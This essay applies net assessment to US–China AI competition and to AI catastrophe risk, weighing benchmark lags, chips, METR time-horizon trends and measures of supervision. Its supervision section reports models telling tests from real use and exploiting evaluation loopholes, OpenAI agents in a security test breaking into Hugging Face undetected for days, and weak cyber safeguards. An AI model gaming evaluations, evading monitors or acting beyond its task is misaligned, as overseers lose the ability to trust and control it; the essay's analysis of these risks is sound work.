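The first analyst was right about Taiwan's position and its direction, and an official who checked only the number of missiles would think his explanation was right too. But the build-up nearly stopped when relations improved, as his colleague's explanation implied. If the official began by thinking the two explanations equally likely, and the three results are independent of each other, he should now give the political one a probability of about 64 percent, a suitably modest change after three observations. If the talks had never resumed, the third forecast could not have been scored, and the official would have learned much less about the cause.

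To give an overall probability, the first analyst also has to estimate China's chance of reaching 1,000 if the condition fails. If missiles have an 80 percent chance of staying cheaper than interceptors, and China has a 90 percent chance of reaching 1,000 if they do and a 60 percent chance if they don't, the overall chance is 84 percent (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6). A Secretary who disagrees with any of the three inputs can change it and recalculate.

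This would not make an office's judgment easy to measure. Readers can learn very little about an analyst from three scores. Ten indicators in each of the Pentagon office's 25 or so net assessments would have produced about 250 scores, although many would have depended on the same events. Analysts could also pad their records with easy predictions, so somebody else should choose some of the indicators. Comparing the analysts' scores with those of a simple rule such as "no change" would show whether they had done so. Some of what matters most, such as whether a government would lose its nerve in a crisis, may have no good indicator. The analyst can still give a probability then, but should tell the reader that no one has tested it.

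### Three meanings of "defensible"

Whether a diagnosis is more likely to be true than a forecast depends mostly on how much each claims, and a full diagnosis claims a lot. If its statements about position, direction, cause and consequence each have an 80 percent chance of being right, and they are independent, the chance that all four are right is only 41 percent. A forecast that China will have more missiles next year than this year could easily be more likely to be true. The arguments about reacting rivals and missing base rates are still reasons to trust a description of today more than a confident prediction about a date 25 years off, and the border forecasts support this. But a forecaster can allow for the same uncertainty by giving a probability closer to the base rate, or to 50 percent if there isn't one.

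A diagnosis is easier to check than a forecast when it concerns public facts about the present. Claims about causes are usually easier to check with a dated forecast, because the analyst has to say in advance what the cause should produce. Tetlock's objection to vague language applies to any diagnosis without indicators. A 25-year forecast is also of little use as a check, since the forecaster may have retired before anyone can score it, so most indicators should be ones that can be scored within about five years.

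A diagnosis exposes its author to much less blame than a forecast does. A forecaster who gives 30 percent to something that then happens will look foolish, even though events with a 30 percent chance should happen about three times in ten. An analyst who writes that the danger is "growing" has little to fear. Some protection from blame is useful if it lets analysts report unwelcome findings, but it benefits the author far more than the reader. The phrase "serious possibility" protected all of Kent's colleagues from blame when the Soviet Union did not attack Yugoslavia, including those who had meant an 80 percent chance.

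## A net assessment of the United States and China in AI

In April 2026 Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, reported that the gap between American and Chinese AI models had "effectively closed" (Business Today, 2026). Two weeks later a US government agency estimated that the best Chinese model it had tested was eight months behind the leading American models. Experts on AI often measure different things, whereas those who argued about NATO in 1988 worked from much the same figures. But much of the evidence on AI is public, so an outsider can attempt a short net assessment and explain the reasoning behind it.

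### Who is competing, and for what

Blue is the United States and Red is China, but companies do most of the AI development on both sides. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead in America. Their Chinese rivals include DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu (GLM).

The two sides are hard to separate neatly. Moonshot prefers to rent its computing power outside China, where it can use American-designed Nvidia chips, and American developers depend on chips from factories in Taiwan. Counting those factories as part of Blue's supply assumes they will stay open and keep complying with American export rules.

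Advantage here means both developing more capable AI than the rival and using it in the economy and the armed forces, since a country could have the best models and be slow to use them. Comparable figures go back to 2023. AI changes so quickly that it would be rash to look much beyond 2030, a far shorter span than Marshall's office used.

### How far behind the best Chinese models are

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs Chinese models on its own servers and compares them with American ones. In April 2026 it gave DeepSeek V4 Pro nine tests in five fields, from mathematics to computer security. CAISI (2026) concluded that the model was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. According to DeepSeek's own results, the model matched American models that were only two months old.

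CAISI combined the tests by treating each model as a student and each task as an exam question. If c is a model's capability and d a task's difficulty, the chance that the model solves the task is:

1 / (1 + 10^((d − c)/400))

GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. A difference of 460 points multiplies the odds of success by about 14. If DeepSeek V4 has a 50 percent chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 has a 93 percent chance. The two look almost equal on a task easy enough for DeepSeek V4 to solve 95 percent of the time, because GPT-5.5 solves it 99.6 percent of the time.

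CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 scored 96 or 97 percent on three sets of mathematics problems, while GPT-5.5 scored 96 to 100 percent. The gap was larger on PortBench, a test of rewriting programs in another language, where DeepSeek V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. PortBench is unpublished, so DeepSeek could not have trained its model on it. CAISI also chose its tests before seeing any results, whereas DeepSeek chose which results to include in its own report.

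Stanford's conclusion rests on a less demanding comparison. According to a summary from Fudan University in Shanghai, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led the best Chinese model by 2.7 percent on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those in chess, with the top models at around 1,500. If the 2.7 percent is a share of such a rating, as seems likely, the lead is about 40 points, and users would prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. This is good evidence about everyday use but poor evidence about the frontier, because most people's questions are too easy to separate the best models.

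CAISI has an interest in the outcome, since NIST, its parent agency, describes it as part of an effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI has a political agenda, and notes that its chart shows the gap widening while an index from the private firm Artificial Analysis shows it holding fairly steady. The direction of any bias is unclear, because a large lead flatters American industry while a small one helps anyone asking for tighter controls. CAISI did check its set-up by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores, but outsiders still can't rerun its unpublished tests. In July its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* found that Chinese model comparable to an American one only six months older, a result that an agency determined to show a widening gap would not have published.

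### Lags that measure something else

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it reported that since January the best "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The leading open models are Chinese and the leading closed ones are American, but this does not necessarily mean that China is four months behind.

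Epoch sorted the models by how their developers release them, so its open-model lag can differ from China's lag. Its data include open models from OpenAI and Google and a closed Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, which customers can use only over the internet. If Alibaba released a closed model just short of the best American one, China's lag would shrink but the open-model lag would stay the same. If OpenAI released its best model openly, the open-model lag would disappear even though China had come no closer to the United States.

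On the same index, Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to about the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14. This gap is longer than the open-model lag. The May study's later start explains at most part of the difference, because in October 2025 Epoch AI had put the average open-model lag at only three months. The most likely other reason is that for much of that period some of the best open models were American, notably Meta's Llama series.

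Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. This figure is also easy to misuse, because AISI tested only the models' ability to attack computer systems and warned that readers could infer nothing about other abilities.

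The range also covers two different kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 was four months behind and DeepSeek V4 was five. On simulated networks, where a model must carry out a long attack by itself, GLM-5.2 was almost seven months behind. DeepSeek V4 did worse on these networks than a seven-month-old model that was not at the frontier even when new, so its lag on long attacks must be more than seven months. AISI considered the network results weaker evidence because it had fewer of them.

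The warning got little attention in news coverage. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) mentioned cyber capabilities in its first sentence but not in its headline. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* cited Epoch AI for a gap "in intelligence" of six to seven months between GLM-5.3 and a leading Claude model. The figure probably came from an October study, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, that found this gap in cyber capabilities.

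A Chinese model can trail American models by different amounts in different capabilities. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model's cyber capabilities matched those of an American model four months older, while its overall capabilities matched those of one six months older. Treating the cyber lag as the overall lag would understate China's lag by two months.

| Published figure | What was compared | Field | Lag |
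|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to about December 2025 | Chinese and American models | General | 7 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 and American models | Five fields | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models | General | 6 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Two Chinese open models and closed models | Cyber | 4–7 months |
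| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open and closed models | Cyber | 6–7 months |

Even a correct lag in months does not measure the gap in capability between a model and the current best. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index 3.4 months after an American model had reached that level, but the best American model was already at 60. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows the same thing in July. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but never ran code of its choice on the target in 41 attempts at exploiting browser flaws, while the strongest American models succeeded in about 20.

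The date of the comparison matters as well. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Kimi K3 had not become any worse, but American companies had released new models. If a country's best model is g months behind on the day of its release, and its developers take T months to replace it, the average lag is:

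g + T/2

If a Chinese company releases a model every six months, and each is four months behind the American frontier at release, the lag grows from 4 months to 10 before the next release and averages 7. If the interval doubles to 12 months, the average rises to 10, although each new model is as close to the frontier as before. Actual lags are less regular because several Chinese companies release models at different times, and American progress also comes in jumps. But a writer can still make China look closer by quoting the lag on a release day, or further behind by quoting it a few months later.

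### Chips, power, people and money

China's main shortage is of advanced chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough computing power for training (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026). Counting only the chips inside China would understate what its developers can use, because some rent chips abroad. Since 19 November 2026 a US Commerce Department rule has required licences for overseas data centres that provide large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies.

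Chinese developers have built competitive models with less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and that OpenAI used about 11 times as many for GPT-5, though it calls the second estimate speculative. Moonshot released its model less than six months after OpenAI's, and it scored 148 on Epoch's index, compared with 150 for GPT-5. Chinese engineers may be more economical because they have to be. Following also takes fewer resources than leading, since a follower knows which approaches work. American companies also point to distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to distillation campaigns. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance.

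China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that this matters little for now, because industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity and more power cannot make up for a shortage of chips. She also points out that China generates less electricity per person, but this argument is weaker because a data centre needs a grid connection and spare capacity nearby, regardless of the country's population. Her point about chips is the most important, because cheap power lets China run less efficient chips but would help much more if Chinese factories could make enough of them.

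The United States appears to be keeping most of its Chinese-born AI researchers but attracting less new talent from abroad. Qian cites research that followed 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, and found that 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. But The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that the movement of AI talent to the United States has fallen by 89 percent. If both figures are right, the United States has many researchers but is adding new ones more slowly, which would show in its models only after some years. For now, American labs can also offer more computing power and, by Qian's estimate, about eight times the pay.

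Stanford put private AI investment at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. These figures exclude government funds and probably much of what companies like Alibaba spend from their own profits, so the true ratio must be lower. Still, if American developers have spent several times as much for a lead of some months, either extra spending does little to speed up frontier development or Chinese developers are getting part of the benefit of American spending.

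### Who uses it

The evidence here is much thinner. Chinese models are cheap, which should help them spread. UK AISI paid $15.17 a task for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2 on tasks that both models could solve every time. DeepSeek V4 cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks from which Anthropic made its fortune.

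Use of a Chinese model does not necessarily give China an advantage. Cursor, an American coding company, built its own model on top of an open Chinese one. A Chinese developer such as Moonshot or DeepSeek may gain reputation from this, but the American firm keeps the customers. According to the Stanford figures, China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate, but most industrial robots do not need anything close to a frontier model. Neither the use of Chinese models nor the rate of robot installation shows which country's firms get more out of AI.

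The two countries' armed forces are even harder to compare. Both countries keep their most important military uses of AI secret, and budgets and speeches show only what officials intend. Krepinevich also argued that better technology achieves little in an army that has not reorganised to use it. An assessor would want to know which units train with AI every week, what their officers let it decide, and whether it still works when the enemy jams communications. Without that information, the assessor should enter "unknown" in the table.

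| Field | Who is ahead | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | United States | High |
| Advanced chips | United States, with Taiwan's factories | High |
| Electricity | China, though chips limit its value | High |
| Research talent | United States, with fewer people arriving | Moderate |
| Private investment | United States | High |
| Cheap models that others can build on | China | Moderate |
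| Use by firms | Unknown | – |
| Use by armed forces | Unknown | – |

### Why the two sides behave differently

Chinese companies mostly let anyone download their best models, while American companies mostly keep theirs closed, and the reasons are mainly commercial. OpenAI and Anthropic earn their money by selling access to models that nobody else has. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was only $105 million, according to CAISI. A company with so little revenue can win users and a reputation abroad by letting people download its models, and it needs fewer chips if customers run them on their own hardware. This may change, because a Chinese company that reached the frontier would have the same reason to close its model as OpenAI has. Alibaba already keeps some of its models closed.

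Export controls are an American strength because so much of the world's chip supply depends on American designs and on allied companies. They also suit the way Washington works, because the Commerce Department can write a rule without building anything. The contest over chips has followed the three-step exercise from the competitive strategies programme: the United States restricted exports to China, Chinese developers rented the same chips abroad, and the United States then restricted the renting. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot is already responding by looking for computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

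That last response could eventually weaken the controls. Chinese developers prefer Nvidia's chips, so without the American rules Huawei might have struggled to persuade them to rewrite their software for its chips. The rules gave them much of their reason to do so, and DeepSeek and Z.ai now both work with Huawei. The controls also hurt Blue through lost sales and, according to Tom's Hardware, unused computing capacity in Asian data centres.

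Analysts can also easily give the controls too much credit, as Weinberger's staff did with the bombers. Z.ai has missed its planned November date for GLM-5.5, but the rule took effect only on 19 November, and one of the newspaper's anonymous sources attributed part of the delay to better protection against distillation. A company delayed by ordinary engineering problems would also have an incentive to blame the controls.

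China has the advantage in electricity because its government plans and finances power stations years before anyone has ordered the power. American developers have to deal with local permits, private utilities and waiting lists for grid connections. The Chinese approach produces some waste but also spare capacity. That capacity is of little use to China's AI companies as long as the country is short of chips. If both countries had plenty of chips, it could become one of China's most important advantages.

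State direction is the asymmetry Americans are most likely to overrate. Beijing publishes ambitious plans for AI, and Qian complains that foreigners read these as descriptions of what China has already done. For example, she says Beijing calls data a strategic asset, but Chinese companies have little incentive to share theirs and still buy specialised training data. Cold War analysts who saw a strategy behind every new Soviet missile made a similar mistake.

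### Answers to Marshall's four questions

*Does the United States have a problem?* Yes, its lead over China in frontier models is short. Confidence that the lead exists is high, because Epoch, CAISI, AISI and even Arena agree on it. But a Chinese model can probably match any American model's capabilities within a year, and the Chinese model is often one that anyone can download.

China's best models are probably six to nine months behind America's in general capability (moderate confidence). The lag is shorter on release days and in some narrow fields. In late November, the best American model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model scored 47. That gap was much wider than in the summer, though Artificial Analysis had recently changed the index in ways that hurt Chinese models.

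The United States' position relative to China was roughly steady until the middle of 2026 and has probably improved since then. Confidence in this is low. The improvement covers only four months, less than one release cycle, so the next good Chinese model could erase it.

A shortage of computing power is probably the main cause of China's lag, with a likelihood of perhaps 65 percent. The chief alternative is that Chinese developers depend on distillation, or training on the outputs of American models, and so can never get far ahead of what they copy. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation would slow interim updates first, while the limits on rented chips would hit the large training runs behind new flagship models. The two causes therefore lead to different expectations for 2027, especially because Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on rented chips than their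 rivals do.

| Indicator, if the November rule stays in force | If computing power is the main cause | If copying is |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot has not released Kimi K4 by the end of May 2027 | 75% | 50% |
| At the end of 2027, DeepSeek or Z.ai ranks above both Moonshot and Alibaba on Epoch's index | 65% | 50% |
| By the end of 2027, a model trained only on Chinese chips comes within eight months of the frontier on Epoch's index | 15% | 35% |

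These probabilities are rough judgments with no track record. Combining the first row with the 65 percent gives a 66 percent chance that Kimi K4 will not be out by the end of May (0.65 × 0.75 + 0.35 × 0.5). The third row matters most for policy, because export controls will lose much of their force if Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether it can. The chance that a Chinese model will take first place on Epoch's index before 2028 is much smaller, perhaps 7 percent.

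### Other assessments, and a proposal from 2023

Published comparisons tend to address only the first two questions. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an October story in the state newspaper *China Daily*, put the gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record and close to Stanford's figure. Someone who saw only these two figures would expect China to catch up soon, while someone who saw only CAISI's chart would expect the opposite. Both would have the numbers right, but a percentage or a lag doesn't show what is causing the trend, so it gives no reason to expect the trend to continue.

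A 2023 proposal went further, recommending net assessment for long competitions over technologies such as AI and biotechnology. The assessor would start with organisations, asking what the teams inside each AI company want, which factions have influence, and what the company believes its advantages are. The assessor would also use simple models and standard data covering long periods, and consider whether the rivals could limit or avoid the competition.

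The comparison above follows part of that advice by explaining open release through how companies earn money, but it barely covers factions inside Moonshot or OpenAI, which outsiders rarely see. A deeper difficulty is that young companies may not have lasting habits. DeepSeek and Moonshot both date from 2023, while the Soviet air force that Marshall studied had existed for decades. The behaviour of ministries, chipmakers and power companies is probably a safer basis for a long-range judgment.

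Under the proposal, exploiting a rival's weaknesses is suitable only when the rival cannot be befriended and the weaknesses are lasting and predictable. China's chip shortage may not qualify, since Beijing and Huawei are trying to end it.

### Whether the comparison encourages a race

An assessment that scores two countries against each other may make them compete harder. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over China allows. On that view, someone who mistakes the four-month open-model figure for the US–China gap will think America has time for a much shorter pause than someone who uses Epoch's seven-month figure.

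Qian doubts that a better number would help. When she asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer, and the policies implied that a larger lead is always better. She thinks fear of losing drives the debate, and people pick out whatever evidence confirms it, such as a returning scientist or a power station. If she is right, a careful assessment would calm very few people, and they would repeat an alarming sentence from it much more widely than the rest.

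The objection is a reasonable criticism of the questions chosen, since none of Marshall's four questions is about whether both countries would be better off with an agreement. But refusing to compare the two countries would not stop the race, because newspapers and companies with something to sell would go on publishing estimates of how far one is behind the other. Qian herself uses measured gaps to argue that the fear is exaggerated.

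A diagnosis of causes can also show that there is more room to slow down than the lag suggests. Suppose the United States leads by L months and stops. If Chinese developers carry on at full speed, they catch up in about L months. If they partly depend on new American models to learn from, they slow down as well, to some fraction r of their former speed, and the lead lasts:

L / r

If the United States leads by seven months and Chinese progress falls to half speed during a US pause, the pause could last 14 months before China catches up. If Moonshot is right that its gains come from its own work rather than copying, Chinese progress would stay closer to full speed and the pause would have to be shorter. People who accuse China of large-scale copying should therefore worry less about a pause than people who don't, though in Washington the same people often worry about both.

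Both governments also face the danger that criminals will use AI for cyberattacks. In one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a corporate network without human help, and UK AISI and CAISI found that its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model, so a criminal could use it against a weakly defended company in Shanghai as easily as one in Chicago. Chinese officials have warned publicly about AI's threats to security, and The Korea Times describes growing concern in both capitals.

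The United States and China may fail to reach a deal even when they face the same danger. A limit on the open release of models would hurt China more than the United States, because Chinese companies depend on open release to win users. Beijing would probably want something in return, most obviously access to chips. Nobody proposed such an uneven trade at the 1958 talks on surprise attack. An assessor who has listed the asymmetries between the two countries is well placed to notice when they could trade different things, if asked to look for such trades as well as to judge which country is ahead.

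## Diagnosing the risk of an AI catastrophe

A net assessment needs at least two sides. When those sides are the United States and China, the assessor can study each country's budgets, ministries and companies. But many of the disasters people fear from AI would not come from a rival state. A criminal gang might use a model to shut down a power grid, or an AI system might pursue aims its developers never intended and resist their attempts to stop it. In such cases, the assessor first has to decide what to compare.

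Two obvious candidates for net assessment are the competition between attackers and defenders in computer security, and the growth of AI capability against the growth of people's means to understand and supervise AI systems. In both, one side is much easier to measure than the other.

| Side | What analysts can measure | What has no agreed measure |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attackers | Success at simulated attacks, cost per attempt | How much AI adds to real attacks |
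| Cyber defenders | Time taken to install fixes | How hard a typical network is to break into |
| AI capability | Test scores, length of tasks completed | Judgment in open-ended work |
| Supervision | Researchers' time, published safety plans | The chance that people would notice a dangerous system and stop it |

### Attackers and defenders

The contest between attackers and defenders in computer security resembles the ones Marshall studied, because both sides are organisations with budgets and habits. Ransomware gangs reuse methods that have paid before, and many hospitals keep using old equipment for years.

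There is a good deal of evidence about attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science guided by more than 100 experts, cites security analyses by AI companies that indicate criminals and state-linked groups are using AI tools in their operations. Fattahi (2026), in a commentary of the same title, highlights the finding that AI agents have reached the top 5 percent in cybersecurity competitions.

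Such tests show much less about defence. Testers use the same simulated network for every model to make the results comparable, so its defences don't improve as real ones might.

An example with invented figures shows why the two sides have to go into one calculation. When a software company publishes a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw it repairs. If attackers need *a* days to turn the flaw into a working attack, and a hospital takes *d* days to install the fix, the hospital is exposed for this many days:

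d − a

Suppose AI cuts the attackers' time from 20 days to 2 and the hospital's from 30 days to 20. The hospital's exposure rises from 10 days to 18, even though the hospital has become a third faster. An assessor who looked only at hospitals would report an improvement.

AI could also shift the balance the other way. A company can use a model to find flaws in its own software and repair them before release. A large software firm has the staff to do this, while a small hospital depends on its suppliers, so the balance may be improving for the firm and getting worse for the hospital. In late 2026 an assessor could say with confidence that AI is making attackers more capable, but not that defenders in general are falling behind. Even a clear answer about hospitals would be little help in judging the risk of a catastrophe, because an attack that blacked out a country would have to get through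 quite different defences.

### How fast capability is growing

METR's task-length data are the best-known evidence on whether AI capability is growing faster. A system's "time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. If the horizon doubles every D days, then in a year it grows by a factor of:

2^(365/D)

In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox advises policymakers to watch the curve's slope more than its latest point. But the slope depends on the start date the analyst chooses. In January, METR (2026) published three doubling times that differ mainly in how far back the data go.

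| Data used | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon this implies for September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 14 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 24 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 49 hours |

The last column is a rough test of the three trends. It starts from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025 with a horizon of 320 minutes, and extends each trend over the 283 days until OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra.

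METR published its next large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year. If a working week is 40 hours, the trend since 2024 came closest to predicting Astra's horizon. An official who had preferred the trend since 2019, because it covers the longest period, would have expected a horizon about a third as long.

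But the shortest period isn't always the right one to use, because it contains few models and a handful of releases can change the result. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Five months later, METR's figure for the period since the start of 2024 was 89 days.

The measured growth rate also depends on the choice of tasks. In its January revision, METR added 73 tasks and removed 15. Its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. On the old tasks, the doubling time since 2024 had been 109 days, which is tenfold growth a year. Changing the tasks raised that to 17-fold.

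The longest tasks are the least reliable part of the measure. In the January set, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that when Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours in February, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) concluded in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that nobody could tell whether the latest acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. In May, METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it then had. The November update added much longer tasks, which should help but also makes comparisons with January less exact.

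Even if task times were measured perfectly, the time-horizon scale would be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising an AI's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in 2023, and OpenAI's o1 had one of about 40 minutes in December 2024. So the leading models crossed the easy range of 2 to 30 minutes just when the trend seems to speed up, and some of the apparent acceleration may come from the scale. The scale can't explain all of it, because the best Claude model's horizon rose from 60 to 320 minutes between February and November 2025, well past the easy range, doubling about every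 113 days.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more generally that no measure of AI capability has equal steps the way a thermometer does, so an analyst can't strictly say how much better one model is than another. If he is right, the analyst can still rank models and say that capability is rising, but claims that it is "accelerating" need much more care.

### Benchmarks and real work

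Critics also doubt that METR's tasks represent real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR acknowledges: a computer can score every task, no other agents are involved, and few tasks penalize mistakes or limit resources. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* objects that a 50% success rate does not measure reliability.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026, agents working alone in the company's own research succeeded at 46 percent of tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13 to 35 percent. So the task length at which agents succeed about half the time is only a few hours at OpenAI, roughly a tenth of Astra's score on METR's tasks.

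The length of tasks that agents can complete is still growing fast. Agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the task length at that level of success at least doubled in seven months. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses a stricter standard of 80 percent success and finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extensions of METR's trend predict. Both findings can be true if agents are getting better at hard tasks faster than they are becoming reliable at easier ones. Slow gains in reliability do little to reduce some dangers, because an attacker who can try a hundred times doesn't need a reliable tool.

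One possible cause of the fast growth is that AI now helps to build AI. METR worked with Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks before publishing its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The blogger thezvi quotes its main conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI and saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but said its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the work.

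Outsiders can't check the claim about cause, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. As for the public evidence, The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports staff estimates that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. If those estimates were right, a twelvefold gain for individuals produced only a twofold gain for the company, so something else must be limiting progress. Staff may instead have overestimated their gains.

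### The missing measure of supervision

More capable AI makes a catastrophe more likely only if people's ability to supervise it fails to keep up. The evidence on whether supervision is keeping up is mostly about effort. OpenAI reports that the working weeks its researchers documented on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent from January to September 2026, a rate of about 2.4-fold a year. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025.

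The 2.4-fold growth in safety work and the tenfold growth in time horizons have no common unit, so comparing them doesn't show whether supervision is falling behind. Nobody knows whether a model with ten times the horizon needs ten times as much supervision, twice as much, or a kind that nobody has invented. A count of safety researchers, like a count of tanks, also measures an input rather than a result.

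A better measure would show how often supervision works. One approach is to plant harmful actions in an AI agent's work and record how many the monitors catch. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes the methods for measuring automated monitors as still under development. Planted actions may also be easier to spot than those a capable system is trying to hide. Tests of the model itself are also hard to interpret. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a model that passes may be safe or may have recognised the test.

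Another approach is to record how long developers take to notice when something goes wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI didn't discover that its own agents had probably carried it out until four days later.

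Developers train models largely by rewarding success, which works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Much of the work of supervising AI can't be checked this way. In METR's November tests, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If this pattern persists, as it may, AI will speed up the work of making models more capable by more than it speeds up the work of judging whether they are safe.

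But the same weakness could also slow capability research, because choosing a research direction takes judgment too. And some supervision is easy to check. At OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, compared with 25 percent of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

A diagnosis from late 2026 might therefore read: "AI capability on checkable tasks is growing several-fold a year. Effort on supervision is growing too, but nobody can measure what it achieves. Supervision is probably falling behind, because the training methods that improve AI fastest need answers that a computer can check." Confidence would be high in the first sentence and fairly low in the last. Two indicators for the end of 2027 could help test it. Their probabilities are again rough judgments.

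| Indicator | If supervision is falling behind | If it is keeping up |
|---|---|---|
| METR's researchers judge at least a quarter of AI-designed evaluations useful | 30% | 60% |
| In 2027, a developer again learns of an attack by its own AI system after the victim has announced it | 60% | 30% |

### The International AI Safety Report as a diagnosis

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the closest public equivalent to a net assessment of these dangers. It makes an integrative judgment, which is an overall conclusion drawn from several kinds of evidence that no single field's method can combine. Its evidence includes laboratory tests, companies' accounts of cyberattacks, and surveys of how many people use AI.

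Like Marshall's office, the Safety Report offers a diagnosis and makes no specific policy recommendations, but it was produced much more openly. It had more than 30 writers, and its reviewers included representatives nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, including China. The writers had full discretion over the text, so no government could veto a finding. False statements are more likely to be caught when so many people read a document before and after publication, although having so many reviewers probably favours cautious wording.

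The report describes an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, they may lock in measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report tries to ease the dilemma by setting out what researchers know and what they don't yet know.

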